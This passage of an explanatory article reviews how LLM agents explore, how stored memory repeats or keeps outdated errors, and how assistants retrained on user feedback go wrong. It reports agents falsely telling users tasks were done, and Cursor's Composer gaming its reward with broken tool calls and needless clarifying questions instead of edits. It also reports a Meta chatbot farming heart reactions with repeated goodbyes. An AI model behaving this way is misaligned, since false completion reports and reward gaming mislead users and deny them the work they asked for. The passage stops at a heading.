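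Both faults can occur in a single run, with over-reaction causing rigidity. When an agent keeps an average, the nth result moves that average by 1/n of the error, so the correction strength falls from 1 for the first result to 1/2 for the second and 1/50 for the fiftieth. In the greedy example, a single failure took A's average to zero and the agent stopped choosing A, so it collected no more results that could change the average. A lesson written after one chance failure can have the same effect on later tasks if it stops agents from trying the tool.

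Slow learning can also make an agent rigid. In the learning model that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results, when the planets were equally rewarding, each result moved a planet's estimated value by only 9% to 22% of the difference between the result and the estimate. Suppose that the rate is 20%, both values start at 0, and X gives a reward of 1 once. Its value rises to 0.20, then falls to 0.16 after one failure and 0.13 after two. Y's value is still 0, so an agent that always chooses the higher value never leaves X. The fitted choices were nearly deterministic, but the estimate of how deterministic they were lay at the upper limit the researchers had set, and they leave open whether the learning model itself is wrong.

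### Training that lowers regret but abandons good options

Training can teach a model to explore more. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The share of options tried by the smallest Gemma2 model fell during the early updates, but after 30,000 updates it had risen by 12%. Adding a reward of 1 each time the model tried a new option raised the share further, from 50% to 70%, and lowered regret.

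But lower regret does not guarantee better exploration. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit tasks of 50 rounds and tested them on 64 runs of 300 rounds. Some models learned from the rewards. Others learned from UCB, either by studying worked examples or by earning a reward whenever their choice matched UCB's. The table shows results for the larger model on tasks with five options.

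| Policy | Average reward | Best option chosen | Runs that never chose the best option from round 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on task rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy choice | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

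The model rewarded for matching UCB chose the best option more often than UCB did, yet also abandoned it in more runs. The second difference amounts to six runs against three, which could easily be chance. The explanation that Chen and colleagues found in the model's written reasoning makes it more credible. In 98% of its answers, the model mentioned a changed version of the bonus:

c·√(ln(n + 1) / n)

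The changed rule omits the round number t, so the bonus of a neglected option no longer grows. In the two-option example, take c = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used for UCB. After A's one failure, its score under the changed rule stays at 0.42 while B's never falls below 0.5, so the agent never returns to A. Under the standard rule with the same c, the agent returns to A around round 12.

Rewarding the model for imitating UCB encouraged it to choose greedily. Late in a run, UCB nearly always chooses the option with the highest average, so a model can match most of its choices without learning when to explore. The model also made arithmetic errors, and when it departed from its own formula, it made the greedy choice more than 86% of the time.

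The untrained model never abandoned the best option, but it spread its choices so widely that it earned the lowest reward. Yet the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, often settled early in the delegation test, which had two options and a different prompt. A model's tendency to explore can therefore vary between tests, so one bandit test is not enough to measure it.

### Moving the exploration rule outside the model

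Since models can misapply a rule that they can state, Choi and colleagues tested whether doing the calculation for them would help. They gave Qwen2.5-7B two peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time and counted the runs in which it chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. With the ordinary prompt, this happened in 50.0% of runs, the rate expected if the model picked a peer at random and stayed with it. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced the rate to 23.3%. When a separate program calculated the scores and the model only had to read them, the rate fell to zero and regret fell by about half. A program that applied UCB without the model did no better than this combination.

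A simpler remedy is to make the agent try every option once before it chooses freely. This produced the largest improvement in Schmied and colleagues' experiments, bringing the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model close to UCB's performance. But the greedy agent in the worked example had also tried both options once, and it still settled on the wrong one. Trying each option once ensures that the agent doesn't overlook any, but an unlucky result can still lead it to abandon a good option.

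Raising a model's temperature makes its output more random, but this does not replace a rule that favours uncertain options. At the highest temperature, Gemini-2.5 switched planets after 51% of its failures in the unequal version of the planet game. Its total reward fell from 74 to 50, which is what random choice would earn, and about 2% of its answers were invalid.

Random choice can still outperform an agent's own judgement when no option stays best. In a larger experiment by Choi and colleagues, ten agents each held one passage of text, and only two passages contained the evidence for a given question. Agents told to balance exploration and exploitation when choosing whom to consult had higher regret than agents that consulted peers at random. A method that calculated a bonus from the history and content of the peers' answers had lower regret than either. All these methods need a reward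 the agent can measure and options it can try repeatedly, and each exploratory choice may fail.

### Do reasoning models explore better?

Models that write out their reasoning before answering often do better, at least when the options stay the same. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and with people who played the same games. More reasoning made choices less random and increased directed exploration, the deliberate choice of uncertain options. In a two-option task extended to 300 rounds, models in their stronger reasoning modes had about as little regret as UCB.

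The improvement was uneven. The main fault of most ordinary models was exploring too much and too randomly, not committing too early. o3-mini, by contrast, settled too soon on options that led early. In the planet game, where the models were very rigid, they could answer with only a single token (a word or part of a word), which left no room for written reasoning.

In a harder task, four options had average rewards that drifted over 300 rounds. The 31 human players had the lowest regret. Reasoning brought the models closer to them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard bandit algorithms, though each version of a model had only 15 runs. Even so, the models showed almost no directed exploration. The standard UCB bonus suits this task poorly because it counts every past trial equally, even if the option's average reward has changed since.

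GPT-5 explored somewhat more than GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B in the delegation test, but it still often settled early. When four different models consulted one another on difficult science questions, GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. None of these studies tested the newer models from Nakayashiki's experiment. Those models chose almost perfectly when given a complete log and an irrelevant note, which shows that they can use evidence well but not that they can collect it.

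### Longer tasks with more feedback

A choice in a bandit task affects only what the agent earns and learns, but in many other tasks it also changes the situation the agent faces next. More feedback does not always help the agent in these tasks. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, had two small models move through a grid to a target, one step at a time. They started with a basic prompt and added one kind of information at a time. The table gives the percentage of 100 attempts that reached the target within 100 steps. The 9×9 grid had an internal wall with a gap.

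| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: 5×5 | 16×16 | 9×9 with wall | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: 5×5 | 16×16 | 9×9 with wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 98 | 98 | 31 | 80 | 100 | 29 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 98 | 94 | 36 | 92 | 97 | 35 |
| + effects of earlier moves | 96 | 64 | 22 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| + reward for each move | 93 | 63 | 18 | 63 | 89 | 0 |
| + total reward | 95 | 79 | 30 | 61 | 99 | 10 |
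| + model's summary of its own strategy | 33 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 69 | 20 |
| Random moves, for comparison | 44 | 11 | 6 | 44 | 11 | 6 |

Llama did worst when it reread its own summary. Adding only that summary to the basic prompt reduced its success to zero in all three grids. Yang and colleagues suggest that the summaries contained misleading or irrelevant information. An agent that rereads a bad early strategy at every step may also stick to it, though success rates alone cannot confirm this. Qwen's results followed no such simple pattern, and in the smallest grid it did better with all the feedback than with the basic prompt. The researchers also tried two reasoning models, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1 14B, but asked them for a complete plan at the start, so that test doesn't show how reasoning models use feedback.

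Larger and newer models also struggle when feedback is partial and conditions change. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) designed a grid game in which an agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only the 5×5 area around it, and up to 20% of the squares may be displayed incorrectly. Moves sometimes fail, conditions shift every 25 steps, and some squares have hidden rules that the agent can discover only by experimenting. Each model played 50 games at each grid size.

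| Model | Success, 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B (without reasoning) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report that some agents committed too early to a guess about the hidden rules and did not revise it when conditions changed. The four stronger models paid for extra information mostly at the start and then concentrated on moving. This is sensible when conditions are stable, but it leaves an agent with outdated information after they change. GPT-5 mini did the most early checking and needed the fewest steps in the games it won, though it did not win the most games.

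When the researchers varied one difficulty at a time, moderate noise seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Being moved to another square every ten steps also seemed to help GPT-5.2, possibly by forcing it to explore. But the researchers ran only five games per setting. At a 50% success rate, the standard error for five games is 22 percentage points, so the apparent benefits may be luck.

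## Stored experience that repeats errors or goes out of date

Some agents in the grid game kept an outdated guess until the game ended. An agent with a memory can carry a bad guess into every later task. A stored lesson may be wrong from the start, for example if the agent blamed a working tool for a chance failure, and the error may then spread to later runs and lessons. A lesson may also be right when the agent stores it but become wrong when a tool changes.

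### How an error outlives the rule that caused it

Deleting a bad rule from memory may not remove its error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent that does household tasks has a stored rule to search every cabinet and drawer before it goes to an appliance, although each task begins by listing where the appliances are. The error can then survive as follows:

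1. The agent follows the rule in a small kitchen. It wastes steps but finishes within its limit of 50.
2. The memory system stores the run as a success.
3. A pruning program deletes the rule. The stored run stays as it was.
4. A model reads several stored successes to find what they have in common. They all include the search, so it writes a new rule that recommends searching.
5. In a larger house, the agent follows the new rule and runs out of steps.

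In error propagation, by contrast, the agent simply retrieves an existing error and follows it. Wang and colleagues write the probability that one round of rule-writing reproduces an error and stores it as a product:

P = q · α · η

Here q is the probability that the model reads at least one run made under a faulty rule, α is the probability that its new rule is then also faulty, and η is the probability that the system stores this rule. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the system would store a faulty rule derived from those runs 16% of the time. Deleting the old rule protects future runs, but q stays above zero while the earlier runs remain available. A system could stop the process by excluding those runs or by rejecting every faulty new rule, if it could recognise them.

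The evidence for error reproduction in practice is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if agents' success rate on test tasks was at least five percentage points lower when they retrieved the rule than when they did not. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other rules, with the largest gap, 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. But a rule and its descendant may apply to the same kind of task, and if those tasks are hard, both rules will look harmful even if neither is. A flag could also be based on only three retrievals, and a 50% success rate measured on three tasks has a standard error of 29 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that the audit cannot establish cause and that they do not have the number of rules in each group.

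### Keeping the runs and discarding the advice

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, which stores every run with its outcome but no rules. Before each task, the system retrieves similar past runs and uses them in one of four ways. It can show them to the agent unchanged, extract action patterns from successes, write a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. It picks the way that has worked best on similar tasks, with an exploration bonus for those it has rarely tried. After the task, it stores the new run and discards any advice it generated.

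The experiment covered ALFWorld, WebShop (finding a described product in a simulated shop) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments in a text world). In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks, updated its memory and then took a test on held-out tasks. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks the agent completed in the tenth round's test, averaged over three repetitions.

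| Model and benchmark | No memory (ReAct) | Reflexion | Raw runs | Written rules | Runs and rules | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
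| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Temporary guidance scored highest in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, it scored below Reflexion on ALFWorld, by about one task out of 134, and below the combination of runs and rules on ScienceWorld.

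These results don't fully support the paper's title. Agents with stored rules beat agents without memory in all nine settings, and agents with both stored runs and rules did so in eight. Adding rules to raw runs lowered success in seven settings, so the table supports the narrower claim that this addition usually hurts. Some stored rules did serious damage. With Llama on ALFWorld, ExpeL, an older system that keeps a list of rules, completed only 7.2% of tasks.

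A separate comparison changed only whether the system stored its advice for later tasks or discarded it. Discarding it raised Llama's success from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen gained 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points, respectively. Storing advice therefore lowered success in these settings, but direct reuse of bad advice could explain the whole loss without any error reproduction. Error reproduction could also occur under Anti-Persistence, the condition that discards advice, because temporary advice still shapes the runs that the system keeps.

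The advantage over raw runs also depends on the settings. With Qwen, Wang and colleagues tried eight alternative settings, which varied how many past runs and outcomes the system consulted and how quickly it discounted old outcomes. All eight still beat raw runs on ALFWorld, but on WebShop they scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% for raw runs.

### Agents copy the runs they retrieve

Raw runs can spread errors too. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored run was good, but it leads the agent to repeat mistakes when the run was bad.

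They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each began with 100 to 180 examples and then followed a different policy for storing its own runs. In the table, the strict judge compares each run with the correct answer, as a stand-in for careful human review.

| Policy | Hospital records: accuracy (%) | Driving: success (%) | Network attacks: accuracy (%) |
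|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add runs approved by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, and delete unhelpful runs | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Add runs approved by the strict judge | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, and delete unhelpful runs | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Adding every run was worse than adding none for all three agents, though only slightly for network attacks. For the first two agents, adding only runs that passed the strict judge was much better than adding all or none.

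The deletion policy removed a stored run if, after about five retrievals, the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. This helped all three agents under the strict judge but hurt two of them when a language model was the judge, because an inaccurate judge sometimes causes good examples to be deleted. Deleting rarely used runs was safer but mainly saved space. Under the strict judge, it cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 runs to 302 without lowering the agent's accuracy.

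To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected paths from the start. The gap grew over time when the agent stored every run or relied on the language model's approval. It shrank with the strict judge, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own selected runs than with the corrected paths. This is stronger evidence than the audit of flagged rules, because only the content of the examples changed. But it covers only errors that an agent copies from runs, so it does not show that a model writes the same errors into new rules.

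Both studies found that the quality of stored experience matters, and they differ less on raw runs than they seem to. Anti-Persistence also keeps failed runs, but labels them as failures and draws action patterns and plans only from successes. It therefore needs a reliable success signal as much as selective storage does.

### Good experience, badly rewritten

A memory can also become faulty even when every run in it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, all of which it could solve without memory. The model rewrote its memory after each puzzle, with the correct solution available. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote the memory once, using all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle.

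The drop from 19 to 10 may overstate the damage, because some of the original successes could have been lucky. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, with ten runs per condition, average success fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten passes of rewriting. It fell partly because the models combined lessons from unrelated puzzles, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and, when the puzzles were too alike, wrote lessons that fitted only those puzzles.

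Newer models show a similar rise and fall even when they control their own memory and can delete or revise anything in it. The table gives their success on the same kind of puzzle.

| Model | No memory | Highest point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its starting point, but the other three lost all their gains or more. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping records of the original runs and rewriting lessons only occasionally. They also acknowledge that these records grow without limit, so agents will eventually need a way to condense them.

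### Where memory helps

Well-managed memory can raise an agent's success rate considerably. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, built a system that stores lessons from successful runs and deletes any lesson that has been used at least five times and helped in half or fewer of those uses. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the system raised Qwen3-8B's average success from 15.0% to 24.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 27.2% to 42.0%. On a second benchmark, BFCL-V3, memory fixed 17 of Qwen3-8B's failures and introduced two new ones.

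Most of the benefit on BFCL-V3 came from choosing which lessons to store. Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.3% of the time without memory, 40.8% with lessons from every new run, and 44.3% with lessons from successes only. Letting the agent retry failed tasks and keep the lessons that worked raised this to 45.0%, and deleting stored lessons raised it to 45.2%. Deletion had a larger effect on the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeded, raising it from 64.7% to 68.0%. Cao and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model with memory outperformed the 14-billion-parameter model without it. It did so narrowly on the four-attempt measure, but its average success rate over both benchmarks was slightly lower, at 34.9% against 35.6%.

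*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* recommends linking lessons to the runs they came from and tests this with a system called WikiTrace. Averaged over eight sets of tasks, agents scored 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone, and 90.2 with the same lessons linked to their runs. The links also reduced the failure rate on tasks that agents usually solved without memory, from 6.5% with lessons alone to 4.5%. Agents rerun without memory failed 9.7% of those tasks, so a failure that appears after adding memory is often due to chance.

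Access to the runs may not explain the whole gain. Only the agents with links had instructions to check doubtful lessons, and they outscored the others even in runs where they opened no source. On average, the links raised the cost per task by 17%. The memory also stayed fixed during testing, so the experiment does not show whether links stop errors from building up over many rounds.

Filtering had mixed results in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules before storage, the success rate with stored rules on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A rule that passes a check may still distract an agent that already has better guidance.

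### Experience that was right when the agent stored it

All these remedies judge a lesson by the run it came from or by how well it has worked since. Neither test can show that a tool has just changed. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent's prompt shows the new name, but the agent copies its earlier call. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user it has scheduled the meeting.

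Xu and colleagues built small calendar and task-list services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other one. A third group received only the second task. The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash.

When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded in only 26% to 49%. In 347 of their 348 failures, these agents reported that the task was done.

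Another test stored the experience in four forms. This time, the final request referred to details of the earlier task, so agents could rarely complete it without memory.

| Form of memory | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation, still in the prompt | 7% | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| Memory file written by the agent | 7% | 99% | 72% | 27 |
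| The three most relevant entries from that file | 10% | 96% | 76% | 20 |
| Reusable script written by the agent, with a note | 3% | 91% | 61% | 30 |

Outdated experience was still far better than none here, because it contained details that the agent needed. The full conversation led to the largest loss, so raw records are not always safer than notes. More experience also made agents less careful. Success after a change was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten.

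The main cause was that experienced agents stopped checking. In at most 6% of runs, they searched the documentation before modifying anything. The models differed most in whether they read back the stored result afterwards. In tests where the tool definition or documentation revealed the change, Qwen3.8-Flash always read back the result and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never read it back and succeeded 5% of the time.

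None of the six models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The services were artificial, but their silent acceptance is realistic. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which four of five production services ignored a parameter they did not recognise. When outdated calls stop working, memory can help agents adapt. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes the commands that agents must use. In its tests, memory reduced Qwen 3.6 27B's outdated calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76.

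### Which remedies catch an outdated lesson

Retrieval offers little protection against outdated notes because, as *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out, a note can match the task as closely as before even after the facts behind it have changed. Selective storage and deletion would also miss a silent change if the judge saw only the service's reply, which reports success. Even with an accurate judge, deletion would be slow. Under the rule used by Cao and colleagues, a lesson that helped in all of its first 20 uses would have to fail 20 times in a row before the system removed it.

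Temporary guidance and linked evidence have a similar weakness, because the old runs contain the old call and show that it worked. Anti-Persistence gives recent outcomes more weight when choosing how to use past runs, but not when choosing which runs to retrieve. None of the studies of these designs tested them on silent changes, so this weakness is an inference from how they work.

When a developer knows exactly what has changed, a simple program can repair the memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave Qwen2.5-14B successful ALFWorld runs that used an older command format. The success rate fell from 72.4% without retrieved runs to 20.1% with them. Rewriting 19 of 877 lines in the current format raised the success rate to 82.1%.

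Agents that do not know what has changed in a tool need to check its current state. Xu and colleagues found that a notice saying the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99% when placed beside the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start. Even beside the request, the instruction barely helped if the documentation did not explain what a value meant.

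Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised their success rate from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. These agents needed more than twice as many model calls as an agent with valid experience.

A service can instead return the stored result automatically, which raised success from 45% to 79% in a separate run. But agents do not always use the correct information they receive. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the right, up-to-date value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. When Xu and colleagues had the service return the stored result, 77 runs still failed. In 59 of those, the agent received a result that showed the error and made no further attempt to correct it.

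## Assistants retrained on their users' immediate reactions

An agent's memory is text, so a developer can read it and delete bad entries. Some companies also run an outer loop that updates the model's weights using customer feedback, such as kept or undone edits, complaints, and thumbs-up clicks. A bad lesson learned this way reaches everyone who uses the model, and developers can't remove it by deleting a single note.

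### Rewards from accepted and rejected suggestions

The coding-tool company Cursor first used this method on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with three values: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

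0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, exceeds 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows nothing when the chance is lower. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

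### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so a user's reaction to its work is harder to turn into a number. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
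3. A training program uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check for regressions, meaning tasks that it does worse than the old version.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. One of the regression tests is CursorBench, which uses tasks from the company's own engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, but the median request is only 390 characters long. The model therefore has to interpret vague requests, as it does with customers.

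Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, error margins or starting rates. The first two measures are also close to what the loop rewards, so they provide little evidence about faults that users overlook.

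### Why the loop needs large batches and fresh data

A user may undo a good edit because their plans changed, or keep a bad one without reading it. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy enough to require large batches, but do not say how large.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. Meta tested each version on at least a million prompts. One version raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.1097%, a relative gain of 9.7%. The 95% interval for the increase ran from 0.0007 to 0.0187 percentage points, so even a million prompts barely separated it from zero. With 10,000 prompts per version, the expected counts would have been about 10 and 11 hearts. The interval also assumes that prompts are independent, but Meta assigned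 whole users to a version and one person's reactions are probably related, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

Noisy labels do more harm in testing than in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators compared the same pairs of replies, and a model learned to predict their preferences by training on one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair. Its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% on a test with one random label per pair. The labeling errors largely averaged out during training but hid most of the improvement in the test.

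The data must also be fresh, because Cursor's reinforcement learning method assumes that the rewarded actions came from the model now in training. After an update, earlier reactions are to an older version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on them makes updates more likely to strengthen a behaviour past the point where it helps. A late correction overshoots in the same way in the simple equation for delayed feedback.

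Nie and colleagues tested part of this argument by training the same model on prompts from either recent or older conversations. Recent prompts raised engagement depth (how much active users engage) by 10.6% and engagement breadth (how regularly users engage at all) by 1.6%. The model wrote new replies in both conditions, so the comparison shows that recent prompts help but doesn't test whether recent reactions do.

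However, a fast loop can only use feedback that arrives quickly. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a month later has no effect on the update based on that feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### How Composer learned to avoid penalties

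Some of Composer's tool calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, which seems a reasonable way to clean data. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The training method suggests how this could happen:

1. On a hard task, valid attempts usually fail and receive a negative reward, so training makes them less likely.
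2. An attempt with a broken call receives no reward at all, because Cursor has discarded it.
3. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 100%, so as valid attempts become less likely, broken calls become more likely.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. A valid attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If each broken call earns −1, a valid attempt is again the better choice.

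The second failure involved edits. Part of the reward depended on the code Composer wrote, so it could avoid penalties for bad code by writing none. It learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalised asking too many. With the same invented numbers, a question earns zero, which is more than the expected reward for any edit with less than a 50% chance of success, however clear the request. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas Composer's users are waiting for it to do the work.

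The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula. A crude penalty for asking questions could have caused the opposite fault, making the agent edit code when the user only wanted an answer. Cursor has separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions that call for no edit, so it can check for both faults.

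In both failures, the agent's action determined whether the system recorded a penalty. More data would not have helped, because every new batch would have had the same gap. Monitoring can reveal such gaps if it tracks behaviour as well as reward. During Composer 2's training in simulated environments, Cursor noticed that the model had begun to write long passages of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal. Cursor could then add rewards to discourage such habits.

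### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking occurs when it doesn't. Users may have disliked the broken calls and needless questions, but the reward did not reflect that. Developers can also catch cheating without users. For example, Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks it used to train Composer 2.5.

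Feedback from real users helps when they notice a fault and react to it. It helps less when an edit contains a hidden security flaw, because keeping that edit sends the same signal as keeping a sound one. Some faults make users react more favourably, as Han and colleagues found when they gave more weight in training to the predicted chance of a Love reaction.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
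|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave Love reactions (hearts) at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model that predicted hearts learned this pattern, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye as a result. The version that put the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions that put weight on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that didn't.

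The rate of Love reactions gave no sign of the problem, since the version with the worst fault received the most hearts. Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading the replies. They say helpfulness and safety were maintained, but that is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The lower weight gave a better balance. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, but did not test this.

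Users who give up on a product stop giving feedback. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) study this problem in models that compete for users in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. A model that improves for its existing users can become less attractive to everyone else, which narrows its data further. They propose querying competing models as well, which works if those models are informative enough, for example if one is a known market leader. Cursor's plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations could make this narrowing more likely, although a specialised model may be what those customers want.

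### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

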